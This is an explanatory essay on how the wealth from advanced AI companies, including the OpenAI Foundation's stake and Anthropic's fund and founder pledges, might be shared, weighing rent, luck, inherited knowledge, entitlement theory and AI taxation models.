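# How the wealth created by advanced AI should be shared: distributive principles for windfall gains and philanthropy

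## What is the AI windfall, and who holds it?

The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence have become some of the most valuable businesses in the world within a few years, and their founders, staff and investors hold gains of hundreds of billions of dollars. Two of these companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have said that a large part of their shares will go to public purposes. How the owners should share this wealth is a question of distributive justice, the branch of political philosophy concerned with who should get what, and why. Some philosophers hold that everyone should have enough and that inequality above that line matters little. Others would give extra weight to the worst off, or cap how much anyone may own. Governments decide part of this through taxes, and for now the people who control the shares decide the rest.

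### The terms, and one founder's shares

Earned income is pay for a person's own work, such as a wage or salary. An equity stake is a share in the ownership of a company, and its value rises and falls with the company's. Economic rent is income above the minimum needed to keep a person or asset in its present use. Earned income can include rent. For example, a surgeon who makes $400,000 a year but would keep operating for $300,000 collects $100,000 in rent. The AI windfall is rent on a much larger scale, consisting of gains from advanced AI far above what was needed to attract the work and capital behind them.

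Suppose a founder starts an AI company, draws a salary of $200,000 a year and owns one million shares, initially worth $1 each. Ten years later the shares trade at $500. The founder has earned $2 million in salary and holds a stake worth $500 million. If the founder would have done the same work for the salary plus a stake worth $10 million, then $490 million of the gain is economic rent, and because it comes from AI, it is also AI windfall.

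That sum overstates the windfall because it ignores the risk of failure, and most start-ups fail. If the founder had a one in twenty chance of success at the outset, a stake that pays 200 million on success and nothing on failure was worth 10 million on average. So it took a prize of 200 million to draw the founder in, and the windfall shrinks to 300 million. Both calculations depend on numbers that nobody can look up, such as what the founder would have settled for and how likely success seemed. This is one reason people can agree on the definition of a windfall and still disagree widely about its size.

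The gain is also in shares, not cash. If the share price halves before the founder sells, the stake falls to 250 million dollars, but the windfall on the second calculation falls by five-sixths, from 300 million to 50 million.

Anthropic's seven co-founders each held shares worth about 20 billion dollars at the company's initial public offering in November 2026, five years after they started it. The amended prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each of them at the end of September, and the offering price was 83 dollars a share.

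### OpenAI's charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's board and received 26 percent of the shares, then worth around 130 billion dollars, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

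The first tax filing since that change gives a higher figure. The New York Times obtained the filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpts its report. On December 31, 2025, the foundation held about 140.2 billion dollars in OpenAI equity and rights to another 26.8 billion dollars' worth of shares, 167 billion in all. It started that year with about 14 million dollars on hand. By estimated assets, it is now the largest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

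This pool has the firmest legal footing of them all. A charity owns the shares, and American law forbids a charity to hand its assets to founders or investors for their private gain. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also have agreements with OpenAI that cover the nonprofit's control of the company, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. US tax law makes private foundations pay out roughly 5 percent of their assets each year, but the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so that rule does not apply to it. If it did, the required payout on 167 billion dollars would be more than 8 billion a year.

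Nearly all of the foundation's assets are OpenAI shares or rights to further shares, and OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Until they do, the foundation can raise large amounts of cash only by selling privately. Its wealth therefore depends almost entirely on what investors think OpenAI is worth, and the rights are probably more sensitive to changes in that valuation than the shares are.

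### Anthropic's fund, its founders and its staff

Anthropic has made several commitments, which differ in legal standing. The newest is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (October 18, 2026). Anthropic planned to commit 5 percent of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and to let the board add 2 percent more for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. It had not yet disclosed the baseline.

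Eight days later the company filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. The passages on the fund appear in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a comparison of the two documents from a site that says it builds its pages with Claude. By the time of the filing, Anthropic had contributed 846,840,960 shares, 5 percent of the total as of June 30 with options and similar claims counted in. The filing does not mention a stockholder vote. Its baseline is the offer price, so the first step comes at 124.50 dollars a share, the next at 186.75 and the one after that at about 280. To pass a step, the closing price must have been above it on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and the ten-day average just before the new shares are issued must also be above it. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026,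 so no step can be passed before about April 2027.

The steps make the fund grow faster than the company. At 83 dollars a share, the fund's shares are worth 70 billion dollars. At 124.50 dollars, the same shares are worth 105 billion, and an extra 2 percent would add roughly 44 billion. A 50 percent rise in the share price would therefore about double the fund, if the board chooses to issue the extra shares, which it has no duty to do.

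The 5 percent commitment is less binding than it sounds. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, which chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as grants to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. But the shares have so far moved only from the company to its own subsidiary. Until Anthropic's board approves a separate governance structure, the board decides what the fund pays out, and the fund may donate, transfer or sell its shares. Anthropic has ruled out using them for lobbying or political giving. The shares carry no votes while the fund holds them, but such shares generally become ordinary voting stock once an outside buyer has them, so the fund should have no trouble finding buyers.

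The co-founders' pledge is older and larger. All seven have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity in Anthropic. An Associated Press report on KSL, a Utah news site, values the promise at 112 billion dollars at the offer price. This is close to the figure from the prospectus, which lists 1.70 billion shares for the seven, 80 percent of which would be worth 113 billion dollars. The share counts include some stock options, which may explain the difference. The promise is a personal one. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), a Fortune article, describes the pledge in its title and adds that the size of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price. The founders have set no public deadline.

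Employees make up the last part. About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares to charities of their choice. The company matches these gifts with three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer employees. TechCrunch's estimates, which UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* summarizes, put the employees' pledges at about 23 billion dollars and the company's match at about 53 billion, at 95 dollars a share. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before September 30, 2026. That makes the match a firmer obligation than the founders' promise, but the company owes it only if the employees follow through. Many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the gifts will go into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that give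 donors immediate tax relief and let them recommend grants later. Donors cannot take the shares back, but years may pass before a working charity receives the money.

The table shows how much of this depends on the share price. It values the shares counted above at half the offer price, the offer price and the first step, with the employees' 23 billion dollars converted to about 242 million shares.

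| Anthropic pool | Shares | At $41.50 | At $83 | At $124.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund, without additions | 847 million | $35 billion | $70 billion | $105 billion |
| Co-founders' 80 percent | 1,361 million | $56 billion | $113 billion | $169 billion |
| Company match | 550 million | $23 billion | $46 billion | $68 billion |
| Employees' own pledges | 242 million | $10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |

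At the offer price, this comes to about $250 billion. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 20 percent of its shares but gives no breakdown. The four pools in the table add up to about 18 percent. Gifts employees have already made might account for the difference, or it may be due to rounding.

### The rest of the windfall

Most of the wealth is outside these pools. Microsoft held 27 percent of OpenAI after its restructuring, slightly more than the foundation. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent or so, and no pledge covers those shares as a class. The same is true of roughly four fifths of Anthropic's shares. Some individual investors have gone further on their own. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally.

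The other leading developers seem to have nothing comparable at company level. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no listed shares of its own to set aside. Alphabet gives money through its charitable arm, Google.org, but neither Alphabet nor Meta appears to have committed a fixed part of its equity to the public. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised in 2015 to give away 99 percent of their Facebook shares during their lifetimes. That is a larger fraction than Anthropic's founders have offered, but it is also a personal promise, made years before the AI boom.

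In 2012 Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, signed the Giving Pledge, a public, legally non-binding promise by rich people to give away at least half of their wealth. According to a Fortune headline of November 2026, Musk's foundation is worth 16 billion dollars, and most of its 2025 giving went to another Musk nonprofit. When Anthropic announced its fund, Musk recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. He does not seem to have made a similar offer of xAI's shares.

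### From a stock of wealth to a yearly flow

The figure that charities quote most often comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated that AI would soon add between 37 and 100 billion dollars a year to the money that donors intend to give. The method is, in the essay's own phrase, "napkin math":

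- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of a company then worth 850 billion dollars, or about 220 billion.
- Anthropic's founders own about 13 percent of a company then worth 900 billion dollars and have pledged 80 percent of it, or about 90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees have pledged, with the match, about 60 billion.

Together that makes $370 billion, and if the donors want to spend a tenth of it each year, they will need to find $37 billion worth of things to fund. For the upper figure, Ransohoff supposes that both companies double in value and that donors aim to spend 15 percent a year, which gives about $111 billion, rounded down to $100 billion. Americans give around $600 billion a year to charity, so this would increase giving by roughly 6 to 17 percent.

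The essay's inputs have held up reasonably well. The founders turned out to own closer to 10 percent of Anthropic than 13, but the company listed at a much higher value than 900 billion dollars, and the Public Benefit Fund did not exist when the essay appeared in May. Valuing the founders' and employees' pledges and the fund at the offer price, and keeping Ransohoff's figure for OpenAI, brings the stock to about 470 billion dollars, a tenth of which is 47 billion.

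The weak point is the assumption that a tenth of the assets will be paid out each year. Ransohoff defends it by noting that foundations pay out 5 to 9 percent a year on average and donor-advised funds 20 to 25 percent. But the OpenAI Foundation accounts for 22 of the 37 billion dollars, and it approved only about 1 billion dollars in grants in the eight months to early December 2026, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). That is a rate of 1.5 billion a year, less than one percent of its assets. The rate could rise a good deal, since the foundation is a new grantmaker and was still hiring its senior staff this spring. Ransohoff calls the 37 billion a target and says that actual spending could fall well short if donors don't find projects they like.

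People who work in philanthropy have mostly been cautious about how much the AI money will change giving. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), from the donor advisory firm Geneva Global, compares the AI money to earlier excitement over the Giving Pledge and the billions in donor-advised funds, among other things, and concludes that "this isn't going to be as transformative as you think". Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks that AI donors may feel more urgency than earlier ones, but also that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their wealth.

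Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna founded, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 and would be an obvious channel for the new money. Alexander Berger, who runs it, said in July that it might grow a lot, but that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". If he is right, much of the money will have to go through organizations that are still small or do not exist yet.

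### What the money has funded so far

| Funder | Sum | Recipient or purpose | State of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit, 2024 | $7.6 million | Includes $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for the University of California, Berkeley | Paid |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 nonprofits, under a $50 million program for community organizations | Awarded |
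| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | $1 billion | Health research, AI resilience, jobs and communities | Approved; several hundred million paid |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Health and curing diseases; AI resilience | Promised in October 2025, no time frame |
| Anthropic | $200 million | Studying and addressing AI's effects on workers | Committed |
| Anthropic | $50 million | City of San Francisco | Donated |
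| Anthropic | $5 million | Independent research on AI and users' wellbeing | Grant program |
| Anthropic, Claude Corps | At least $4 million, plus fellows' pay | At least 400 host organizations, $10,000 each | Announced June 2026 |

The OpenAI nonprofit's spending has been uneven. It listed $51 million in expenses in 2018 and only $3.3 million in 2019, the year the for-profit subsidiary arrived, according to an Associated Press report in WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Its 2025 grants, about $41 million in the tax filing, come to roughly 25 cents for every thousand dollars the foundation held at the end of that year. The comparison is a little unfair because the foundation received its stake only in late October. The billion-dollar pledge of March 2026 is a better test, and the foundation has approved grants as it promised. The foundation uses "AI resilience" to mean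 work that makes models safer and prepares society for dangers such as biological threats created with AI. Its website describes recent work on public health data, weather and crop forecasts for small farmers, and voice-operated AI, but gives no sums.

Anthropic's own announcement says the company had committed the 200 million dollars for workers before its Public Benefit Fund existed, although UA.News treats the money as the fund's first commitment. The gift to San Francisco did not come from the fund either, and there is no clear sign yet that the fund has paid out anything. Through Claude Corps, Anthropic pays fellows to work at nonprofits and gives each host a grant and free credits for Anthropic's product (Fortune, June 2026). The credits, like the free subscriptions that Anthropic offers to scientists, are hard to count as sharing a windfall, because they also win customers. Anthropic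 itself describes its discounts for nonprofits as having both public benefit and commercial value.

Anthropic's largest recorded charitable expense so far is for matching its employees' gifts. It booked 541 million dollars for this in 2025, about 4 percent of its operating costs and thirteen times what the OpenAI Foundation granted that year. Some of the gifts may still sit in donor-advised funds, so this figure does not show how much reached charities that spend the money on their work.

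Leaving the matched gifts aside, the two companies and the foundation have committed something like 1.3 billion dollars to particular programs, out of pools worth more than 400 billion. The filings don't settle whether a quarter of one company and a fifth of another is a fair amount for their owners to give up, or whether the owners owe anything at all. It also isn't obvious whom they would owe. OpenAI's foundation has put disease and AI resilience first, Anthropic talks about workers who may lose their jobs, and the philosopher Peter Singer sees the same money as a chance to act on extreme poverty, meaning life on less than about 3 dollars a day. For now, the choice among these causes is up to Anthropic's board, founders and staff, and a charity whose directors are nearly all directors of OpenAI as well, and their authority to make it needs to be justified.

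## How do gains from AI differ from earned income?

On most views, a nurse's salary belongs to the nurse. If an AI founder's shares belong to the founder in the same way, giving some of them away is pure generosity, and outsiders have little ground to complain about the amount or the cause. If the founder's claim is weaker, other people may have a say in both.

### One founder's gain, taken apart

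The founder in the earlier example drew $2 million in salary over ten years and ended up with a million shares worth $500 million. The company had a one in twenty chance of success, and the founder would have joined for a stake worth $10 million on average. Suppose also that the founder bought the shares with $1 million of savings.

At the start, the stake was worth $25 million on average, a twentieth of $500 million. The founder needed only $10 million of that. About $2.6 million of the $10 million is a return on the founder's $1 million in savings, which would grow to that amount in ten years at 10 percent a year. Anyone who put money into the company would have wanted at least that much on average. The other $7.4 million is pay for ten years of long hours on a modest salary. The remaining $15 million is economic rent, because the founder would have started the company without it. If the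 company succeeds, each part is worth twenty times as much.

| Part of the stake | Average value at the start | Value after success |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the founder's savings | $2.6 million | $52 million |
| Pay for work, taken in shares | $7.4 million | $148 million |
| Economic rent | $15 million | $300 million |
| Total | $25 million | $500 million |

Luck has no separate row because it affects all three. The stake was worth $25 million before anyone knew whether the company would succeed, so $475 million of its final value comes from the company being the one in twenty that did. The other nineteen founders had equally good plans and worked just as hard, but got nothing.

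How much of the gain counts as rent depends heavily on the odds of success. If the odds were one in ten, the rent rises to $400 million. If they were one in fifty, there is no rent, because the prize would have to be $500 million for the gamble to be worth $10 million. A company that succeeded also tends to look like a safer bet in hindsight than it was.

For Anthropic's co-founders, the answer depends less on the exact odds of success. Each held about $20 billion in shares at the offer price. If a co-founder would have joined for a stake worth $10 million on average, $20 billion was more than enough unless the odds were worse than one in 2,000. As senior people leaving OpenAI, they may have needed $100 million, which raises that threshold to one in 200. A company with experienced founders and wealthy early backers probably had a better chance than that. It could also have paid its founders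 well after only moderate success, which makes the rent larger. So most of this gain looks like rent on any reasonable guess.

Like the surgeon's pay, a nurse's wage can include some rent. If the nurse earns $80,000 and would stay for $75,000, the rent is $5,000, about 6 percent of the salary. In the founder's case, rent makes up 60 percent of salary and shares combined. By this measure, the difference between the founder and the nurse is large, but it is one of degree.

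### Effort and luck

Many people think income should reward effort. A founder whose shares rose from $100 to $500 didn't work five times as hard in those years. At 3,000 hours a year, the founder's salary comes to about $67 an hour and the shares to about $16,700. An Anthropic co-founder gains or loses around $2.4 billion for every $10 move in the share price, whether or not they work that day.

But wages don't follow effort very closely either. A nurse's pay goes up in a shortage and a translator's goes down when software improves, even if both work as hard as before. So some people say income should reward contribution instead, and the founder does better by that standard. Suppose 100 million people get $10 a month of value from the company's product, and a rival would have launched the same thing six months later. The company has added $6 billion of value. If the founder is responsible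 for a tenth of that, their contribution is $600 million, which is more than the stake is worth. If the rival was only six weeks behind, their contribution is $150 million. The leading AI companies have often been close behind one another, so the lower figure may be more accurate.

In the second part of *What Is Equality?* (1981), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck from brute luck. Option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out, when the person could have foreseen the risk and declined it. Brute luck is the result of risks people did not choose to take, such as being hit by a meteorite. Dworkin thought that justice need not undo the results of option luck, provided that people started with equal resources and had the same chance to gamble.

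This seems to protect only part of the founder's $500 million, even though the founder chose the gamble and won. The gamble was worth $25 million on average, and the founder would have taken it if it had been worth only $10 million. Very few people get an offer like that. It took a particular education in a particular decade, contact with the right investors and a million dollars to spare, and much of that is brute luck. On Dworkin's terms, a fair gamble at those odds would have paid $200 million. The other $300 million, the same amount as the rent in the table, comes from access to a better gamble than other people could get.

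Wages also depend partly on what Dworkin called brute luck, meaning luck that does not result from a deliberate gamble. A surgeon's salary, for example, depends partly on the luck of having a talent that the market pays well for. Dworkin proposed taxing income on the model of the insurance that people would have bought against lacking such a talent. Workers replaced by AI have bad brute luck, since they did not choose to take that risk.

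### The debt to inherited knowledge

Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and a founder of AI research, thought that very little of anyone's income is their own doing. In *A Basic Income for All*, he attributes the gap between rich and poor countries to differences in resources per person, not to laziness. The most important of these resources is what he calls social capital, meaning stored knowledge and the skills of organizing and governing. He guesses that social capital produces at least 90 percent of income in a country like the United States, so a flat income tax of 90 percent would be morally defensible. He estimates that a 70 percent tax would pay for every government program and a yearly payment of about $8,000 to each inhabitant. People would still keep 30 percent of their income, three times the share he thinks they earned.

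Under Simon's rule, the founder truly earned about $50 million of the $502 million, and a 70 percent tax would leave the founder about $150 million. The nurse on $80,000 would pay the same rate, keeping $24,000 and receiving the $8,000 payment.

Alperovitz and Daly make a similar case from economic history in *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, an extract from their book *Unjust Deserts* (2008). Output per hour of work has risen about fifteenfold since 1870, although people today are no cleverer or harder working than their ancestors. They cite the economist Paul Romer's remark that a college-educated engineer today has the same human capital as one a hundred years ago. Today's engineer produces far more because other people have solved so many design problems since then. They also quote the investor Warren Buffett as saying that "society is responsible for a very significant percentage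 of what I've earned".

They rely on two estimates that, like Simon's, are near 90 percent. Robert Solow calculated that technical change accounted for nearly 90 percent of American productivity growth between 1909 and 1949. William Baumol credited nearly 90 percent of current GDP to innovation since 1870. The three estimates measure different things, so they don't independently confirm one number. Simon's is a rough comparison of countries, Solow's covers forty years of growth, and Baumol's covers the whole of current output. Solow's figure also includes new inventions made during those forty years, some by people who were paid well for them. None of the three measures how much of one person's fortune comes from the past.

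Some of what AI companies owe to earlier work is easy to trace. University researchers kept working on neural networks for decades, partly with public grants from Canada and the United States, when companies had little interest in them. The internet, which supplies most of the training text, grew out of a US defense project. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from a private company, Google, whose researchers published it in 2017 and whose rivals built on it.

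Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, denies that inherited knowledge justifies redistribution and accuses Alperovitz and Daly of misapplying the concept of justice. A simpler objection is that everybody inherits the same public knowledge, so the inheritance can't explain why the founder has $500 million and a classmate does not. Alperovitz and Daly can reply that it explains why the fortune is so large, even if it doesn't explain who gets it. In 1900 the same talent and effort might have produced a successful machine shop. *Unjust Deserts* (2009), a review of their book, sums up their view of the self-made man as someone who, in many cases, was simply lucky enough to get there first.

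Their argument supports some social claim on the founder's gain, but it supports one on the nurse's wage in the same way. An older version of the argument singles out rent. According to a review in Dollars & Sense, *Unjust Deserts* by Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly builds on David Ricardo, who showed that forces outside the individual create economic rent, and on John Stuart Mill and others, who concluded that such income should belong to society as a whole. On that version, society has a claim on $300 million of the founder's stake and about $5,000 of the nurse's salary.

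### Other people's writing

The argument from training data is more specific, because living people supplied the material for a particular product. Language models learn from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from about 240 billion unique tokens, the equivalent of a few million books, and that Meta's later Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion. Many of the writers never agreed to this and received neither pay nor credit. The paper lists them among the people who bear the costs of AI without sharing in the profits.

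At 100,000 tokens a book, 15 trillion tokens is 150 million books. If writers as a group had a claim to a tenth of an AI company worth $1 trillion, their $100 billion would come to about $670 for each book's worth of text. Anthropic paid considerably more, roughly $3,000 a book, in a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. So the writers' combined claim could be very large and still pay almost none of them enough to live on.

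When AI companies pay for data, they seldom share later profits. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists 73 data transactions, only six of which mention sharing revenue with the contributors. The buyer often pays a lump sum, usually to a platform that has gathered other people's work. A writer who accepted a flat fee has little reason to complain if the buyer does well, but in many of these deals the writer had no part in the negotiations.

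The usual reply is that human writers also learn by reading, and they owe no royalties to the authors they learned from. A federal judge made a similar comparison in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in 2025 and held that training on books was fair use under US copyright law. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but no person reads millions of books, and few go on to compete with all the authors they have read at once. Paying writers wouldn't necessarily protect their jobs, either. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) presents a model in which creators are better off when the AI company has to pay them, but AI can take over more of their work as a result.

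### Nozick's reply

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick largely rejected arguments about what people deserve. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he held that people are entitled to what they have, whether it came from effort or luck, if they acquired it justly or received it freely from someone who was entitled to it. If someone broke these rules in the past, he argued, justice requires correcting the wrong.

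Nozick imagines a society that starts with whatever distribution of money the reader considers just. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket, a million people come to watch, and he ends the season with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Everyone paid willingly out of money that was rightfully theirs, so Nozick asks what could be unjust about the outcome. The AI founder can make a similar argument, since customers chose to subscribe and investors chose to pay $500 a share. Nozick could grant that the founder did nothing to deserve $475 million of the stake and still insist that the founder is entitled to it.

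The example works partly because the reader has approved the starting point, whereas nobody approved the distribution of schooling, savings and contacts that the founder started from. If a company trained its models on pirated books, Nozick's rule about past wrongs also gives the authors a claim, even though his theory gives founders the strongest protection.

John Locke's theory of property gives more weight to other people's interests. Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* (1689) that people come to own unowned things by working on them, so long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick weakened this condition to require only that taking something not leave others worse off than they would have been if nobody had owned it. A medical researcher who invents a drug and charges a high price meets this condition, because without the researcher there would be no drug. Nozick also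 did not count the harm a seller suffers from a new competitor, so under his version a translator who loses customers to an AI system has no complaint against the people who built it.

Locke's own wording is stricter, and AI companies have the most trouble satisfying it when they use a resource that others share. Faivre and Cen report that an electric utility in the part of Ohio with the most data centers told households to expect their bills to rise by $27 from June 2025, partly because of the centers' demand. Those households have a fair complaint, but it supports compensation for their higher bills, which would be small compared with the windfall.

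Founders and investors often argue that they took the risk and should get the reward. This is a good argument for the founder's $200 million, because smaller prizes would not have been worth the risk. It is weaker for a venture capital fund that spreads its money over dozens of companies, and weaker still for an employee who joined when the company was already worth $100 billion. It does not support any of the $300 million beyond what the risk required.

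### What innovators keep

AI companies can also point out that their customers already get most of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the postwar American economy kept about 2.2 percent of the value they created. He based this on two figures, which are given in *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of his study. Innovators capture about 7 percent of the gain in the first year, and their share then shrinks by about 20 percent a year as patents expire and competitors copy their innovations. After ten years it is below 1 percent. Buyers keep the rest, mainly through lower prices.

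Early evidence suggests that AI follows the same pattern. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey that offered about 1,900 American users a random amount between $1 and $500 each to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average user wanted $124.50, which comes to $172 billion a year across 115 million users. The paper compares this with a 2025 forecast that consumers worldwide would pay $14.2 billion for these tools. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the value to American users at $183 billion by July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, as the average person's valuation fell slightly.

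These figures probably overstate how lopsided the split is. The median user wanted only about $11 a month, and if every user wanted that amount, the total would be about $16 billion a year, close to the revenue figure. The revenue figure also leaves out sales to businesses, an important market for the AI companies. But about 12 percent of respondents turned down even $500, so the average could be too low.

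Even if the 2.2 percent estimate holds for AI, it supports the founder's case less than it first appears to. Nordhaus counted only economic rent, the profits above the normal return on investment and risk, so the estimate measures the windfall as a share of the total value created. A small share of an enormous gain can still be hundreds of billions of dollars. Nurses also leave most of the value they create to others, since a patient whose life a nurse saved would gladly have paid far more than the bill.

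Nordhaus also suggested that investors may misjudge how much of an innovation's value its creators can keep. Technology shares gained roughly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. That would have made sense if the companies could capture 90 percent of the value they were creating, but at historical capture rates the gain should have been about $400 billion. If investors are making the same mistake about AI, founders who sell before prices fall will get part of their windfall from the people who buy their shares, not from new value.

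### Does anyone have a claim to pre-tax income?

All of these arguments start from the founder's $500 million to judge how strong the founder's claim to it is. Murphy and Nagel (2002), in *The myth of ownership*, think this is the wrong place to start. They argue that private property is a legal convention partly defined by the tax system, so the founder never owned the full $500 million before the state took its share. Without company law, enforceable contracts and a stock market, there would be no shares to own. The nurse's salary also depends on licensing rules, employment law and, in many places, public money. *The Myth of Pretax Income*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, raises the natural objection that pre-tax income can't be a myth if people can read it on their tax forms. Murphy and Nagel can accept that the number is there while denying that it has any moral weight of its own.

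If they're right, neither the founder nor the nurse has a claim that comes before the rules, so windfalls and wages don't differ in that respect. But the rules as a whole have to be just, and just rules might well tax the founder and the nurse differently.

Critics have attacked this view from several sides. A hostile review in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Property Wrongs* (2003), placed the book close to the despotism of Thomas Hobbes. In *Morals and Markets*, a reviewer objected that the view would let a state pursue good results unconstrained by moral rights. *Taxation and the Moral Authority of Conventions* takes a middle position, granting that property is partly a matter of convention but arguing that the moral reasons for having the convention also limit what a state may tax. For example, if one reason to have property is to let people plan their lives, a tax that made planning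 impossible would wrong them, whatever the law said.

In *On The Right to Private Property and Entitlement to One's Income*, Marmor accepts Murphy and Nagel's conclusion but argues for it differently. He holds that people have a right to the fruits of their labor, but that no one can say what those fruits are without legal and social norms about fair bargaining and pricing. This view seems more plausible, and it restores some of the contrast. A nurse's fairly bargained wage is about as clear a case of the fruits of labor as there is, but it is much harder to say whose labor produced the founder's $300 million of rent.

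### Taxing rent and taxing work

Economists separate rent from wages because taxes on them affect behavior differently, not because one is more deserved. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, define the normal return to capital as the risk-adjusted return needed to bring about a particular investment. A tax on wages may lead a nurse to drop a shift, and a tax on the normal return may lead people to save less, so that businesses have less to invest. A tax on pure rent, the return beyond what was needed, changes neither decision, because the person would have gone ahead anyway. The classic example is undeveloped land, whose owner can't respond to a tax by making less of it.

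If the state takes 60 percent of the founder's shares after success, the founder keeps $200 million, which was just enough to make the gamble worthwhile. The tax raises $300 million and the company still exists. If the state takes 70 percent, the founder never starts the company and the tax raises nothing. A second founder with the same $500 million prize but odds of one in fifty earns no rent, so any tax on the gain would have deterred that founder from starting. Once both companies have succeeded, the two stakes look identical, so the state cannot tell from them which founder's gain contains rent.

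Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that profits that are high after the fact may be rent, or may be compensation for a risk that most people lost money on. In theory, a cash-flow tax gets around this problem by letting investors deduct their full investment at the start and by treating losses the same way as gains. At a rate of 50 percent, the state would in effect pay half of the founder's $1 million and later collect half of the proceeds. It would refund half a million dollars to each of the nineteen founders who failed, $9.5 million in all, and collect $250 million from the one who succeeded. The founder's return on each dollar invested would stay the same. But the tax would not compensate founders for years of underpaid work, and the founder in the example risked more in work than in savings. Korinek and Lockwood also think it would be difficult to treat gains and losses equally in practice.

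A surprise tax on existing shares can't undo work that people have already done, but it would weaken incentives for later founders, who would expect the same treatment. Korinek and Lockwood leave such taxes aside for that reason and because people may see them as expropriation. Founders who choose to give shares away don't lead later founders to expect a tax, which is one advantage of gifts over taxes.

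### What the 2026 models find

Korinek and Lockwood's own model shows why the question matters more as AI improves. They calculate the most that a government could ever raise from taxing work, as a share of the economy. If labor's share of income is $s$ and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people cut their hours when taxes rise, the maximum is

$$\frac{s}{1+\varepsilon s}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5 and labor earning two thirds of income, taxes on labor can raise at most the equivalent of half the economy. If labor's share falls to a tenth, they can raise less than 10 percent, and governments would have to find revenue elsewhere. Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing consumption first, and taxing rent more heavily wherever governments can identify it. If governments can't tell rent from the normal return and must tax both at one rate, the best rate is higher than if there were no rent. Brookings'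 *Public finance in the age of AI* discloses that Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no say in the analysis.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that if AI can do every essential task, nearly all income will eventually go to the owners of computers and robots, so policies will work only if they reach that ownership or the income from it. Ownership is already very unequal. In the United States, the Gini coefficient, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Their conclusion depends on AI replacing people completely, and they offer no view on how much inequality is acceptable. Their earlier paper, *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation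 of AI* (2026), models when a tax on AI should start and finds that the best time is when office workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, cast doubt on whether the windfall can be separated from wages. In their model, pay falls for workers whom AI can replace, even as the economy grows. Pay rises in line with the economy for nurses, managers and others whose work AI assists. It rises faster than the economy for people who build AI, so part of the gain from AI arrives as salary. When a single company controls AI, its profits are at first too small to compensate displaced workers, so the government has to tax the AI builders' pay as well. Later the profits are large enough. The tax on AI builders rises and then falls as AI improves if the aim is only to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living, but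 it has to keep rising if everyone is to gain equally.

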